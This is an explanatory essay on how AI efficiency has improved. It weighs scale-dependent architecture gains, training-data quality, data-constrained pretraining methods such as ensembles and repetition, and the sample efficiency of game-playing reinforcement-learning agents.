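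Switching to Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters also saves more compute at larger scale, but the researchers calculated this gain rather than measuring it. They assumed that developers had been following Kaplan scaling, earlier guidance that puts most of a growing compute budget into bigger models. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan scaling leads to a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on only 43 billion tokens. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, a model with Chinchilla's ratio could reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. That figure uses Hoffmann's original constants, and it falls to about 2.4 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. It's also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan scaling.

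The latest version of the paper puts the total gain over an LSTM at 3,360-fold at a compute scale of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is typical of a notable model in 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan scaling contributes 352-fold, the switch to Chinchilla's ratio 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Using the refitted constants would only shift some of the gain from Chinchilla to the transformer. The total amounts to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 and is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain.

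Efficiency gains were much smaller for developers with small compute budgets. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, compared with about 32-fold from Moore's law alone over ten years.

If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was the growing payoff from one invention, as Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One reader objected that the records after 2018 include models of many sizes in each year, so a statistical fit could in principle separate the effect of new inventions from that payoff, but conceded that the results of such fits are very noisy.

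### A long extrapolation

The largest LSTM in the experiment took roughly 10^17 FLOP to train, so a comparison at 2023 compute extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve must be extrapolated even further. By these fits, matching a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take an LSTM over 10^25 FLOP, about a hundred million times as much as the largest LSTM in the study used.

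Small errors in the slopes change the estimate a lot over such distances. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The estimate also differs between versions of the paper. The ICML 2026 abstract gives 6,930-fold for the same period, while an earlier version gave over 20,000-fold, partly because it extended the curves to about 10^23 FLOP.

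In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of Anson Ho's main objections is to how far the result is extrapolated. Scale dependence might itself change with scale, so a slope measured in tiny models might not hold in large ones. Ho still gives the result "quite a bit of weight", partly because there was already evidence that some designs scale better than others.

Tuning is another weak point. The transformer's scaling exponent agrees with those from other studies, but hardly anyone has studied how LSTMs scale, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. In a similar case, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

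The study may also understate scale dependence, because it treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies the gain keeps growing with compute, but at different rates, so they are better evidence that the gain depends on scale than of how strongly it does.

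The finding that transformers gain more from compute than LSTMs is therefore much better supported than the figure of 3,360. The multiplier more than tripled within the measured range. A reader of Byrnes's essay complained that the study tests only six innovations and leaves out dozens that DeepSeek and other companies have since used. One of the researchers replied that those innovations came after 2023, outside the period the team was trying to explain.

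### The case for data

None of these experiments changed the training text. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of the progress came from changes in training text, and that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain.

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba. Their designs and training set-ups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, made to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 would probably do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover.

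Spending on training data is further evidence for this. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data to AI companies, each had revenue of around $1 billion. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and programmers to build replicas of websites where models can practise tasks.

Millidge acknowledges having no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 example doesn't isolate the effect of text quality, because Qwen3's training set was also much bigger. Companies have spent billions of dollars on data, which shows that they expect it to help, but we can't tell from this spending how much compute the data saves.

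Some readers took the 6.5-fold gap that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained, or the smaller gap in an earlier version, as an estimate of what data contributed. One of Gundlach's co-authors rejected this interpretation in the discussion under a repost of Millidge's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Their measure depends on loss, and better-chosen text may raise test scores a lot while barely changing the loss on a different collection of text. The two arguments are therefore largely about different kinds of progress, and the transformer can explain most of the progress in predicting text even if data explains most of the progress on benchmarks.

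### Crossing old and new methods with old and new text

Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new datasets, with compute held fixed, to see which change matters more. An experiment from September 2026 did almost exactly this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it used one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

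The experimenters trained combinations of these at compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, varying the model size at each budget to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They compared models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss to compare models trained on different texts, because a model has an advantage on text like its training data.

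At 10^19 FLOP, better text data increased compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes increased it 3.7-fold. The reported figure of 3.24 times more gain from data is the ratio of these two multipliers, which exaggerates the difference. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as the recipes, or two-thirds of the combined gain.

They also describe the two gains as mostly independent. If the compute gains were independent, combining the newest recipe with the newest text would reduce the compute needed by about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). But they measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

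The evidence that recipe and text contribute independently comes from test scores at a single compute budget. The experimenters trained each of the 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding one number for the recipe to one number for the text accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% mixes noise with any real interaction between the two. But even if scores add exactly, savings in compute multiply only if scores also rise equally fast with compute for every combination. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute normally adds 3 points, and a better recipe and better text also add 3 points each. Either change alone then cuts the compute needed 10-fold. Together they add 6 points, but if the newest combination gains 5 points from every tenfold increase in compute, that lead saves only about 16-fold instead of 100-fold.

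If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, data's share of the joint gain depends on which change comes first. Adopting the new text first gives a 12-fold gain and leaves only about 1.25-fold for the new recipe. Adopting the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain and leaves about 4-fold for the text. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is therefore between 52% and 92%. Data contributes more than the recipe in either order, but perhaps only slightly more.

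The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. That makes sense for a test of simple questions in English, but the order might well reverse on a programming test. So part of the 12-fold gain may come from training text that resembles the test, the same problem Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with MMLU.

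It's also doubtful that the gain from filtering would hold in much larger models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one can learn almost anything useful, and strict filtering means training it repeatedly on the text that remains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps at small scale but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale while the advantage of filtered text may shrink, so small experiments could easily overstate the role of data. They probably also understate the role of recipes because, as the experimenters point out, many changes to model design were valuable mainly for keeping very large training runs from failing.

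The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a check on the gains from training recipes. Contestants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight chips. Everyone uses the same text, so none of the gains come from data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, March 2026) estimates that contestants cut the compute needed about 30-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year over the seven years since GPT-2.

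This is well above the 1.24-fold yearly gain from recipes in the crossed experiment. Contestants tune every detail for one model size and one target, and the contest's founder has said that some of their tricks probably won't work in larger models. They also made nearly all of this progress in about two years, starting from a GPT-2-style program written in 2024, so the yearly rate depends on treating that program as typical of 2019. Still, the contest suggests that the ablation study tested too few components. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold.

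### Reproducing GPT-2 for $73

In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on a week of computing to train GPT-2. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, his small open-source training program, could train a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in about three hours for $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost had fallen about 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

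Byrnes uses this case to check a broader account of progress, which has five parts:

- Improvements to the core learning method. Apart from the transformer itself and Chinchilla's ratio, Byrnes guesses that these have brought about 10-fold since 2018, or around 30% a year.
- Techniques that let models handle long documents, which Byrnes considers important but can't put a number on.
- Engineering that makes fuller use of particular chips. It can save a lot at first, but it has a ceiling, because no chip can be more than 100% busy.
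- Better data, including distillation from stronger models.
- Changes such as training models to reason at length, which Byrnes thinks "efficiency" doesn't describe well.

For nanochat, Byrnes suggests a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to exactly 600, so their product shows only that this split is possible, and many others would fit equally well. Gundlach, for example, puts the improvement in hardware between 2019 and 2024 at 10-fold or slightly more, which would leave less for the other factors.

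Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations needed. On Byrnes's figures, together they account for a 40-fold reduction in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, so cost can fall 2.5-fold a year while compute efficiency grows much more slowly. Data does seem to matter, since switching to a different dataset in March 2026 cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, offers all this tentatively. It is also hard to reconcile with what some insiders report. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly find "compute multipliers", many of around 1.2-fold, some of 2-fold and a few of 10-fold. He guessed that they combine to give about 4-fold a year, compared with a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year.

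Seven years of 4-fold annual gains would multiply efficiency by about 16,000. Byrnes finds even a 3,000-fold gain unbelievable and suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%, engineers may bring it back to 60% and count that as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But the company's compute has already been counted as growing with the number of chips, so including the 1.5-fold gain counts the same growth twice. Published figures fit this suspicion. A reader of Byrnes's essay listed the share of chip capacity used in large training runs between 2019 and 2025, and it varied by less than a factor of two.

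But Amodei claimed less than Byrnes suggests. His 4-fold rate was a guess about early 2025, not the previous seven years. It also seems to include hardware, because Amodei says the older figure of 1.68 left hardware out. If a dollar buys 30% more operations each year, as Byrnes assumes, removing the hardware gain leaves about 3-fold. Some of that could come from unpublished methods that outside researchers can't test. Ho treats Amodei's figure as support for a gain of several-fold a year, but the figure is weak evidence for that if it includes cheaper hardware.

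Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, but Ho isn't convinced that better data and scale-dependent improvements account for all of that. Some studies of past models tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Scale dependence also can't explain why capabilities improved so much in 2025, when training compute hardly grew. Part of the gap between the experiments and Ho's guess must be due to post-training, which the guess includes but the experiments don't cover. Nobody has run a comparable test of post-training.

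### Better material or better learning

Whether better-chosen text counts as an efficiency gain depends on the kind of efficiency. It clearly raises compute efficiency. One person who replied to Millidge's essay agreed that most progress had come from better data and added that it "still counts". That is a fair answer for someone who wants to know how well a model will do on tasks like those in the test.

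Whether selecting better data improves data efficiency depends on which data one counts. Suppose a developer collects a trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and gets the same performance as from training on the whole trillion. The model has trained on a tenth as many tokens, but the developer still had to collect all of them. The learning method hasn't improved, and it would learn no more from a different text than before.

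Gains from data are harder to separate from gains from algorithms when the method produces the data. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from games it played against itself, and a reader of Byrnes's essay argued that such data is really the output of a better algorithm. The amount of text and the number of passes over it are also choices of method. GPT-2's training made perhaps ten passes over its text, whereas later reproductions usually made one pass over a larger collection. Gundlach estimates that data and its use together produced a gain of about 10-fold for the smallest GPT-2, but that better text alone, at a fixed dataset size, accounts for only 2- to 4-fold. If so, much "data progress" consists of knowing how much text to use and how often to repeat it.

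The source of the gain also affects how far a trend can continue. Most of the collections in the crossed experiment were selected from the same scrapes of the web, and selecting from a fixed stock can only help so much. Companies can pay for new text or generate it, but the experiment didn't test whether that works as well. Text chosen for one kind of task may do little for another, as The Pile's poor results suggest, whereas a method that learns more from any text would help even in fields where little text exists.

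A compute efficiency figure is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers specify the training text as well as the older method and the amount of compute. In the crossed experiment, recipes improved 1.24-fold a year and texts 1.51-fold. Only the rate for recipes measures better learning, and it describes savings in compute rather than data. To find out whether models now need less data, researchers have to fix the amount of text and let compute vary.

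## Training language models on a fixed amount of data

Developers have usually run short of chips before they ran short of text, so they had little reason to ask how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text. That may soon change. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates from 2024 that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only about 3%.

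### How long the text might last

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on high-quality text more than once. FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages, holds 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text.

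Under Hoffmann's scaling law, a developer with four times the compute should use about twice as many tokens. If a developer starts with 30 trillion tokens and doubles that number every year, it would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years. It would reach the low estimate of the supply in under two years and the high estimate in about five. These times are rough because developers can also buy private text or generate their own, but 3% annual growth in the supply hardly changes them.

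### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from scarce text is to train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023 and found that up to four passes lower the loss almost as much as the same amount of fresh text would. After that, each pass adds less. They described the decline with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

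effective data = U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−(P−1)/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, P is the number of passes, and R* determines how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen about 10.5 times. Even endless repetition adds no more than R* times the original text.

Under this formula, another pass over the data never raises the loss. In practice, a model that trains on the same text too many times begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text goes back up. This is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

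### Unlimited compute for 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The usual standard is Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which matches that much text with a model of 10 million parameters. Their largest model was 140 times that size.

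They first tried the ordinary recipe of making more passes over the data and adding parameters, but both eventually led to overfitting. Even when they tuned the number of passes for each model size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss this recipe could reach was 3.75.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and passes all tuned together, every increase in size lowered the loss, following

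L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows without limit, the loss approaches 3.43. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by this limiting loss because no compute budget applies.

They then tried ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models were the same size and trained on the same text, but with different random starting values and a different order of training examples. An ensemble of 300-million-parameter models approached a limit of 3.34 as members were added, and three members were enough to beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that a text contains many useful clues and that separately trained models each learn a different subset of them.

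The ensemble did better when its members were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than was best for a single model, even though each member then overfitted more. This lowered the limit to 3.27. Kim and colleagues then took the limit as both the size and the number of models grew without bound, which gave 3.17.

### Turning a limiting loss into a data multiplier

To find out how much text these improvements are worth, Kim and colleagues trained the ordinary recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve, L = E + A/D^α. The curve shows how much data the ordinary recipe would need to match each new limiting loss, and so gives the data efficiency multiplier:

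multiplier = ((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/α)

In their fits, the floor E is about 1.9 and α is about 0.235. The formula therefore gives the combined recipe a multiplier of (1.85/1.27)^(1/0.235), or about 5. Their more exact figure is 5.17. The table uses their multipliers for three of the recipes and the formula for the two marked "about".

| Recipe | Limiting loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
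| Ordinary, with tuned passes and size | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | about 2.9 |
| The same, tuned as an ensemble | 3.27 | about 3.6 |
| Many very large models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Because the exponent is small, a 15% fall in loss becomes a fivefold saving in data. The small exponent also magnifies errors in the loss. Repeating the single-model experiments changed their limiting loss by at most 0.02, and an error of that size in the combined recipe would still leave its multiplier between about 4.6 and 5.3.

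A bigger uncertainty comes from extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, which nobody can train. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and was worth 3.75 times the data. Their best single model was worth 2.09 times. These figures require much less extrapolation, so they are safer to quote.

### Distillation and mathematics

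An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed this text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary single model, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

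They also distilled one 300-million-parameter model into another of the same size, and the student performed better than its teacher. This is surprising because the teacher had learned only from the original text, and other researchers have found that training models on their own output can make them worse. Mixing in the original text seems to have prevented that. One explanation is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different starting point, much as an ensemble would.

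The lower losses also led to better scores on three simple benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by 9% on average. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes before running these benchmarks, so they can't have tuned the recipes to the tests.

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained with the original settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

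That multiplier overstates the gain. With the original settings, training on 4 billion tokens gave an average of 30.6%. Updating the model after smaller batches of text, with no other change, raised the average to 34.5%. This closed 45% of the gap to the model trained on 73 billion tokens, which didn't use the smaller batches. The multiplier also counts only the mathematical text, not the far larger amount of text Meta had initially used to train the model.

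### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026, the research group Q Labs opened *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a public contest on the same question. Contestants train models on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, an amount some researchers compare to a child's exposure to language, and whoever achieves the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The least restricted track allows a week on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, about 100,000 times the compute used in training a small model for one ordinary pass over the data.

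The organisers' first entry had a data efficiency multiplier of 2.4, and contestants soon raised this to 5.5. On 19 March, Q Labs announced a 10-fold gain in data efficiency from an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total. The ensemble performed as well as an ordinary model would if trained on a billion tokens.

According to the contest's record table, replacing one model with an ensemble of eight cut the loss from 3.402 to 3.264 in a day. Later entries trained each model partly to imitate the one before it, or sent each token through the same layers several times. By late April, the loss had fallen to 3.001.

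Better designs also contributed to the improvement. On a separate track that allows eight chips for one hour, the record loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. The February ensemble had needed almost seven hours on the same number of chips to reach 3.264, so by April contestants reached a lower loss from the same text in about a seventh of the time.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reported a 12.9-fold gain in June. Their method makes ensembles cheaper in three ways:

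- It collects many models from each training run. The learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and the program saves a copy of the model at each low point. The next rise pushes the model towards a different solution.
- After a warm-up, each copy learns from the predictions of the copy before it as well as from the text.
- A small set of extra text determines how much weight each copy gets in the final average. The best choices often include copies that do worse alone but make different mistakes from the others.

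With 256 passes over the data, q0 reached a loss of 3.003. An ensemble of eight separately trained models reached 3.048 with the same total number of passes, a loss q0 could match with only 56. The 12.9-fold result took 960 passes and reached a loss of 2.987. On three simple benchmarks, q0's average score implied a 16-fold gain, but its scores differed from the eight-model ensemble's by little more than the margin of error.

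In March, the organisers suggested that a 100-fold gain might be feasible by the end of the year. As of early December, the highest published figure appears to be 12.9-fold. If the multiplier keeps rising as the loss falls at the rate seen in q0's results, a 100-fold gain would require lowering the loss by about another 0.4 to 0.5. The contest lowered it by 0.415 up to June, mostly in the first month. A 100-fold gain therefore looks very unlikely this year.

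The gain also takes a lot of compute. Over 960 passes, the models processed 96 billion tokens to match what an ordinary model learns from 1.29 billion. If both models were the same size, the compute efficiency multiplier would be about 1/74, without counting the repeated layers. The finished ensemble also takes more compute to run. Mandal and colleagues expect that distillation could fix this, but they didn't try it.

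### Whether repetition keeps its value

Such a trade of compute for data will matter to the largest developers only if it still works with much more text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested this by letting R*, the limit on what repetition can add, vary with the model size N and the amount of fresh text D:

R* = K·(D/N)^ρ·N^σ

They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. This took over 250,000 H100 hours. For repetition, their best estimates were −0.42 for ρ and −0.41 for σ.

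Since the two exponents are nearly equal, model size almost cancels out of the formula, and R* falls about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in text. Endless repetition could add the equivalent of about 30 times the original text at the Slowrun's 100 million tokens, but only about 0.6 times at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. The Chinchilla figure is very uncertain because it extends the fit to a model more than 100 times larger than any trained for the study, and the confidence interval for ρ runs from −0.71 to −0.15.

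The benefit of paraphrasing declined even faster. Qin and colleagues had a language model rewrite each document up to 16 times in formats such as tables and lists of questions. At 20 tokens per parameter, this worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for models above about 190 million. Even where paraphrasing helps, the improvement isn't purely a gain in data efficiency, because the model that wrote the paraphrases was trained on other text.

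*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar formula in November. In that fit, R* rises with the number of tokens per parameter and doesn't otherwise depend on scale. For Chinchilla, R* would be about 7 instead of 0.6. The estimate of 7 is at least as uncertain as the estimate of 0.6, because the fit used models with at most 271 million parameters and runs of at most four passes over the data.

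The disagreement may partly reflect how the two laws combine the loss due to limited model size with the loss due to limited data. When a small model already has plenty of text, further passes barely lower its loss. Qin's law adds the two terms, so it can fit this result only if further passes are nearly worthless. In Huang's law, the larger term almost determines the total, so the passes may be useful even though the model is too small to benefit from them.

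Some evidence supports the second kind of law. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that extra text helps large models more than small ones, which is impossible under a law that simply adds the two terms. A law that links the terms cut the typical prediction error from 0.027 to 0.008. If Huang's version is right, repetition could keep its value at larger scale as long as models grow along with the text.

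### Other ways to spend the compute

Huang and colleagues mainly tested latent feedback, a design in which the model's final internal state for one token becomes part of the input for the next. It uses about 1.2 times as much training compute per token. At equal model size, it saved up to 48% of the compute or 47% of the unique text.

But latent feedback helps least where text is scarcest. With two passes' worth of compute, it required 8% more than an ordinary transformer at 12.5 tokens per parameter and 44% to 48% less at 400. Many deployed models train on far more text than that, and the median model with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters uses 1,040 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, though, the model's size limits performance more than its data does. Huang and colleagues also estimate that spending the same extra compute on a slightly larger ordinary transformer would give a lower loss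 in every case they fitted. Latent feedback does, however, keep the finished model small and cheap to run.

Another idea is pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on artificial sequences, such as correctly nested brackets or the output of simple simulations, before real text. Computers can generate unlimited amounts of such data. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds and found that none beat spending the same compute on real text. With 100 million tokens of real text available, repeating them gave a lower loss than pre-pretraining on any of the artificial data.

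This result is weaker evidence about extreme data scarcity than it seems. The compute budget was 10^18 FLOP, and the best models had 561 million to 708 million parameters. By the usual 6ND formula, that allows only two or three passes over the data, so the artificial data was compared with repeated text that was still nearly as useful as fresh text. Artificial data might compare better with a fiftieth pass, which is much less useful.

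Stern and colleagues also noticed that models quickly lost what they had learned from the artificial data once training on real text began. Mixing in 5% artificial data throughout training prevented this, but the models still didn't become significantly better at predicting real text.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates extra training data from the original collection. It finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one given the other, and uses that model to produce a large new collection. The idea is that a model in ordinary pretraining learns mostly from patterns within each document and misses much of how documents relate to each other. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion training tokens, the method beat repeating the original data at equal compute and achieved a substantial part of the improvement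 that 20 times as much unique text would have brought.

### How much depends on the baseline

A poorly tuned baseline inflates a data efficiency multiplier. In Kim's experiments, strong weight decay alone improves data efficiency 2.29-fold. Measured against a baseline that already uses it, the combined recipe's gain falls from 5.17-fold to about 2.3-fold.

Researchers overestimated the data efficiency of diffusion language models because they compared them with a poorly regularized baseline. Diffusion models learn to fill in randomly masked words anywhere in a text, and several teams had reported that they learn more from scarce data than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result with the usual weight decay of 0.1, with losses of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. Most of the diffusion model's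 apparent advantage had come from overfitting in the ordinary model, although the comparison slightly disadvantages the diffusion model because its loss is only an upper bound.

Xu and colleagues then applied the useful part of the idea to ordinary models, training them with strong weight decay on both normal text and text with random words masked. With 200 million to 400 million tokens, adding the masked text helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data. The gain is modest, but it is measured against a good baseline.

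Stern and colleagues found the same problem with pre-pretraining. They first reproduced a published 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss. When they then changed the scale of the random numbers that represent words at the start of training, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the advantage of pre-pretraining disappeared.

The Slowrun's multipliers depend even more on the baseline, because its reference is an ordinary model trained on its text once. On the reference curve in the q0 paper, q0's model already has a multiplier of about 2.3 after one ordinary pass and about 4 after four. Repeating text four times is not new, so the newer methods account for only a factor of about 3.2 in the 12.9-fold gain.

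This also means the Slowrun figures aren't directly comparable with Kim's 5.17, because Kim's baseline already used the best number of passes. The contest's figures may not all use the same baseline either. A commenter in the *NanoGPT Slowrun* discussion on Hacker News asked why the organisers had compared entries with the speedrun program, which contestants had tuned for speed. Another replied that the program was also much more data-efficient than the original NanoGPT. The later q0 paper uses nanochat as its baseline instead.

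### From 100 million tokens to trillions

MAI-Thinking-1's training text was 300,000 times larger than the Slowrun's. Q Labs chose a small amount of text to make it practical for contestants to try unusual methods, and says it is an open question how those methods will scale.

Kim and colleagues are more optimistic. They repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the combined recipe remained at least five times as data-efficient as the ordinary one. The fitted curves for the three recipes also had similar exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and floors (1.89 to 1.96). If the exponents and floors were equal, the data-efficiency multiplier would be the same at any amount of data.

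However, small differences in the fitted curves would matter a great deal over such a long extrapolation. If the curves for the ordinary and combined recipes had the same exponent and floor, their losses at 20 trillion tokens would differ by only about 0.04, but the fitted floors differ by up to 0.07. The experiments therefore can't establish which recipe would have the lower loss at that scale, let alone that the combined recipe would save five times the data.

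Gains can disappear much sooner than that. When Stern and colleagues added pre-pretraining before training on a fixed amount of real text, it helped with 50 million and 100 million tokens, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion, at least with well-chosen starting values. Ensembling and strong weight decay have held up better, since Kim's results cover 1.6 billion tokens, but this is still less than a ten-thousandth of the text in a large modern training run.

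Compute would be a problem even if the methods worked equally well. q0 uses 18 parameters for every token of text, whereas Hoffmann's ratio is one parameter for every 20 tokens. At q0's ratio, 30 trillion tokens would require models with 540 trillion parameters. Training them for 960 passes would take about 350,000 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass over the same text. If compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that amount would take about nine years.

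Versions that use less compute could arrive much earlier. Four passes over the data take only four times as much compute as one, and training a small ensemble and then distilling it adds a manageable amount. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining has already worked with up to a trillion training tokens, so it is better evidence for large models than any result from the Slowrun. A two- or threefold gain for the largest developers therefore seems plausible, but a 10-fold gain would depend on methods that nobody has tested near that scale.

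## How much experience game-playing agents need

Language models learn mostly from text that people have already written, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning produces much of its own data. It acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Researchers can count every action an agent takes in a video game, so games provide the longest direct record of how much data AI systems need.

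Game-playing agents can need enormous amounts of experience. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it first learned to imitate the moves in 971,000 human games, which is about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Twelve agents then trained for 44 days against each other and against saved copies of themselves, with each agent playing 16,000 matches at once. A 2026 LessWrong post estimates from the training speed that the twelve agents gathered 13,300 years of experience in total, or about 1,100 years each. For an earlier and weaker version, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports up to 200 years per agent.

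### Doubling times from published training curves

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measured how quickly the amount of experience agents need was falling. Dorner chose a score that an early algorithm had reached, then used the training curves in later papers to find how many samples (frames or steps of play) each newer algorithm needed to reach it.

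On 57 Atari games, efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months (a 1.6- to 2.3-fold gain per year), depending on which early algorithm set the target. On tasks where an agent moved a simulated body, efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it saw only images. The figures for images are the least reliable because the benchmark was only about two years old.

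The most ambitious projects used more and more data. DQN, the 2015 agent that started this line of work, trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. By 2020 the largest project used 90 billion frames, or 48 years. The best median score doubled every 12 months when agents could train on any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more data.

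Some of the efficiency gain came from tuning existing agents rather than from new ideas. Researchers made Rainbow, an agent from 2017, more than 10 times as data-efficient by retuning it, mainly so that it trained more often on the frames it had. They hadn't done this earlier because simulated frames were so easy to generate. Tuning gains like this are one-off, so the trend may slow once researchers have tuned everything.

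### Two hours of Atari

Dorner's data end in 2020, and nobody appears to have published a successor. Research has since concentrated on Atari 100k, a test that fixes the amount of data and compares scores. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is slightly under two hours of play. Researchers then rescale the results:

normalised score = (agent − random play)/(human − random play)

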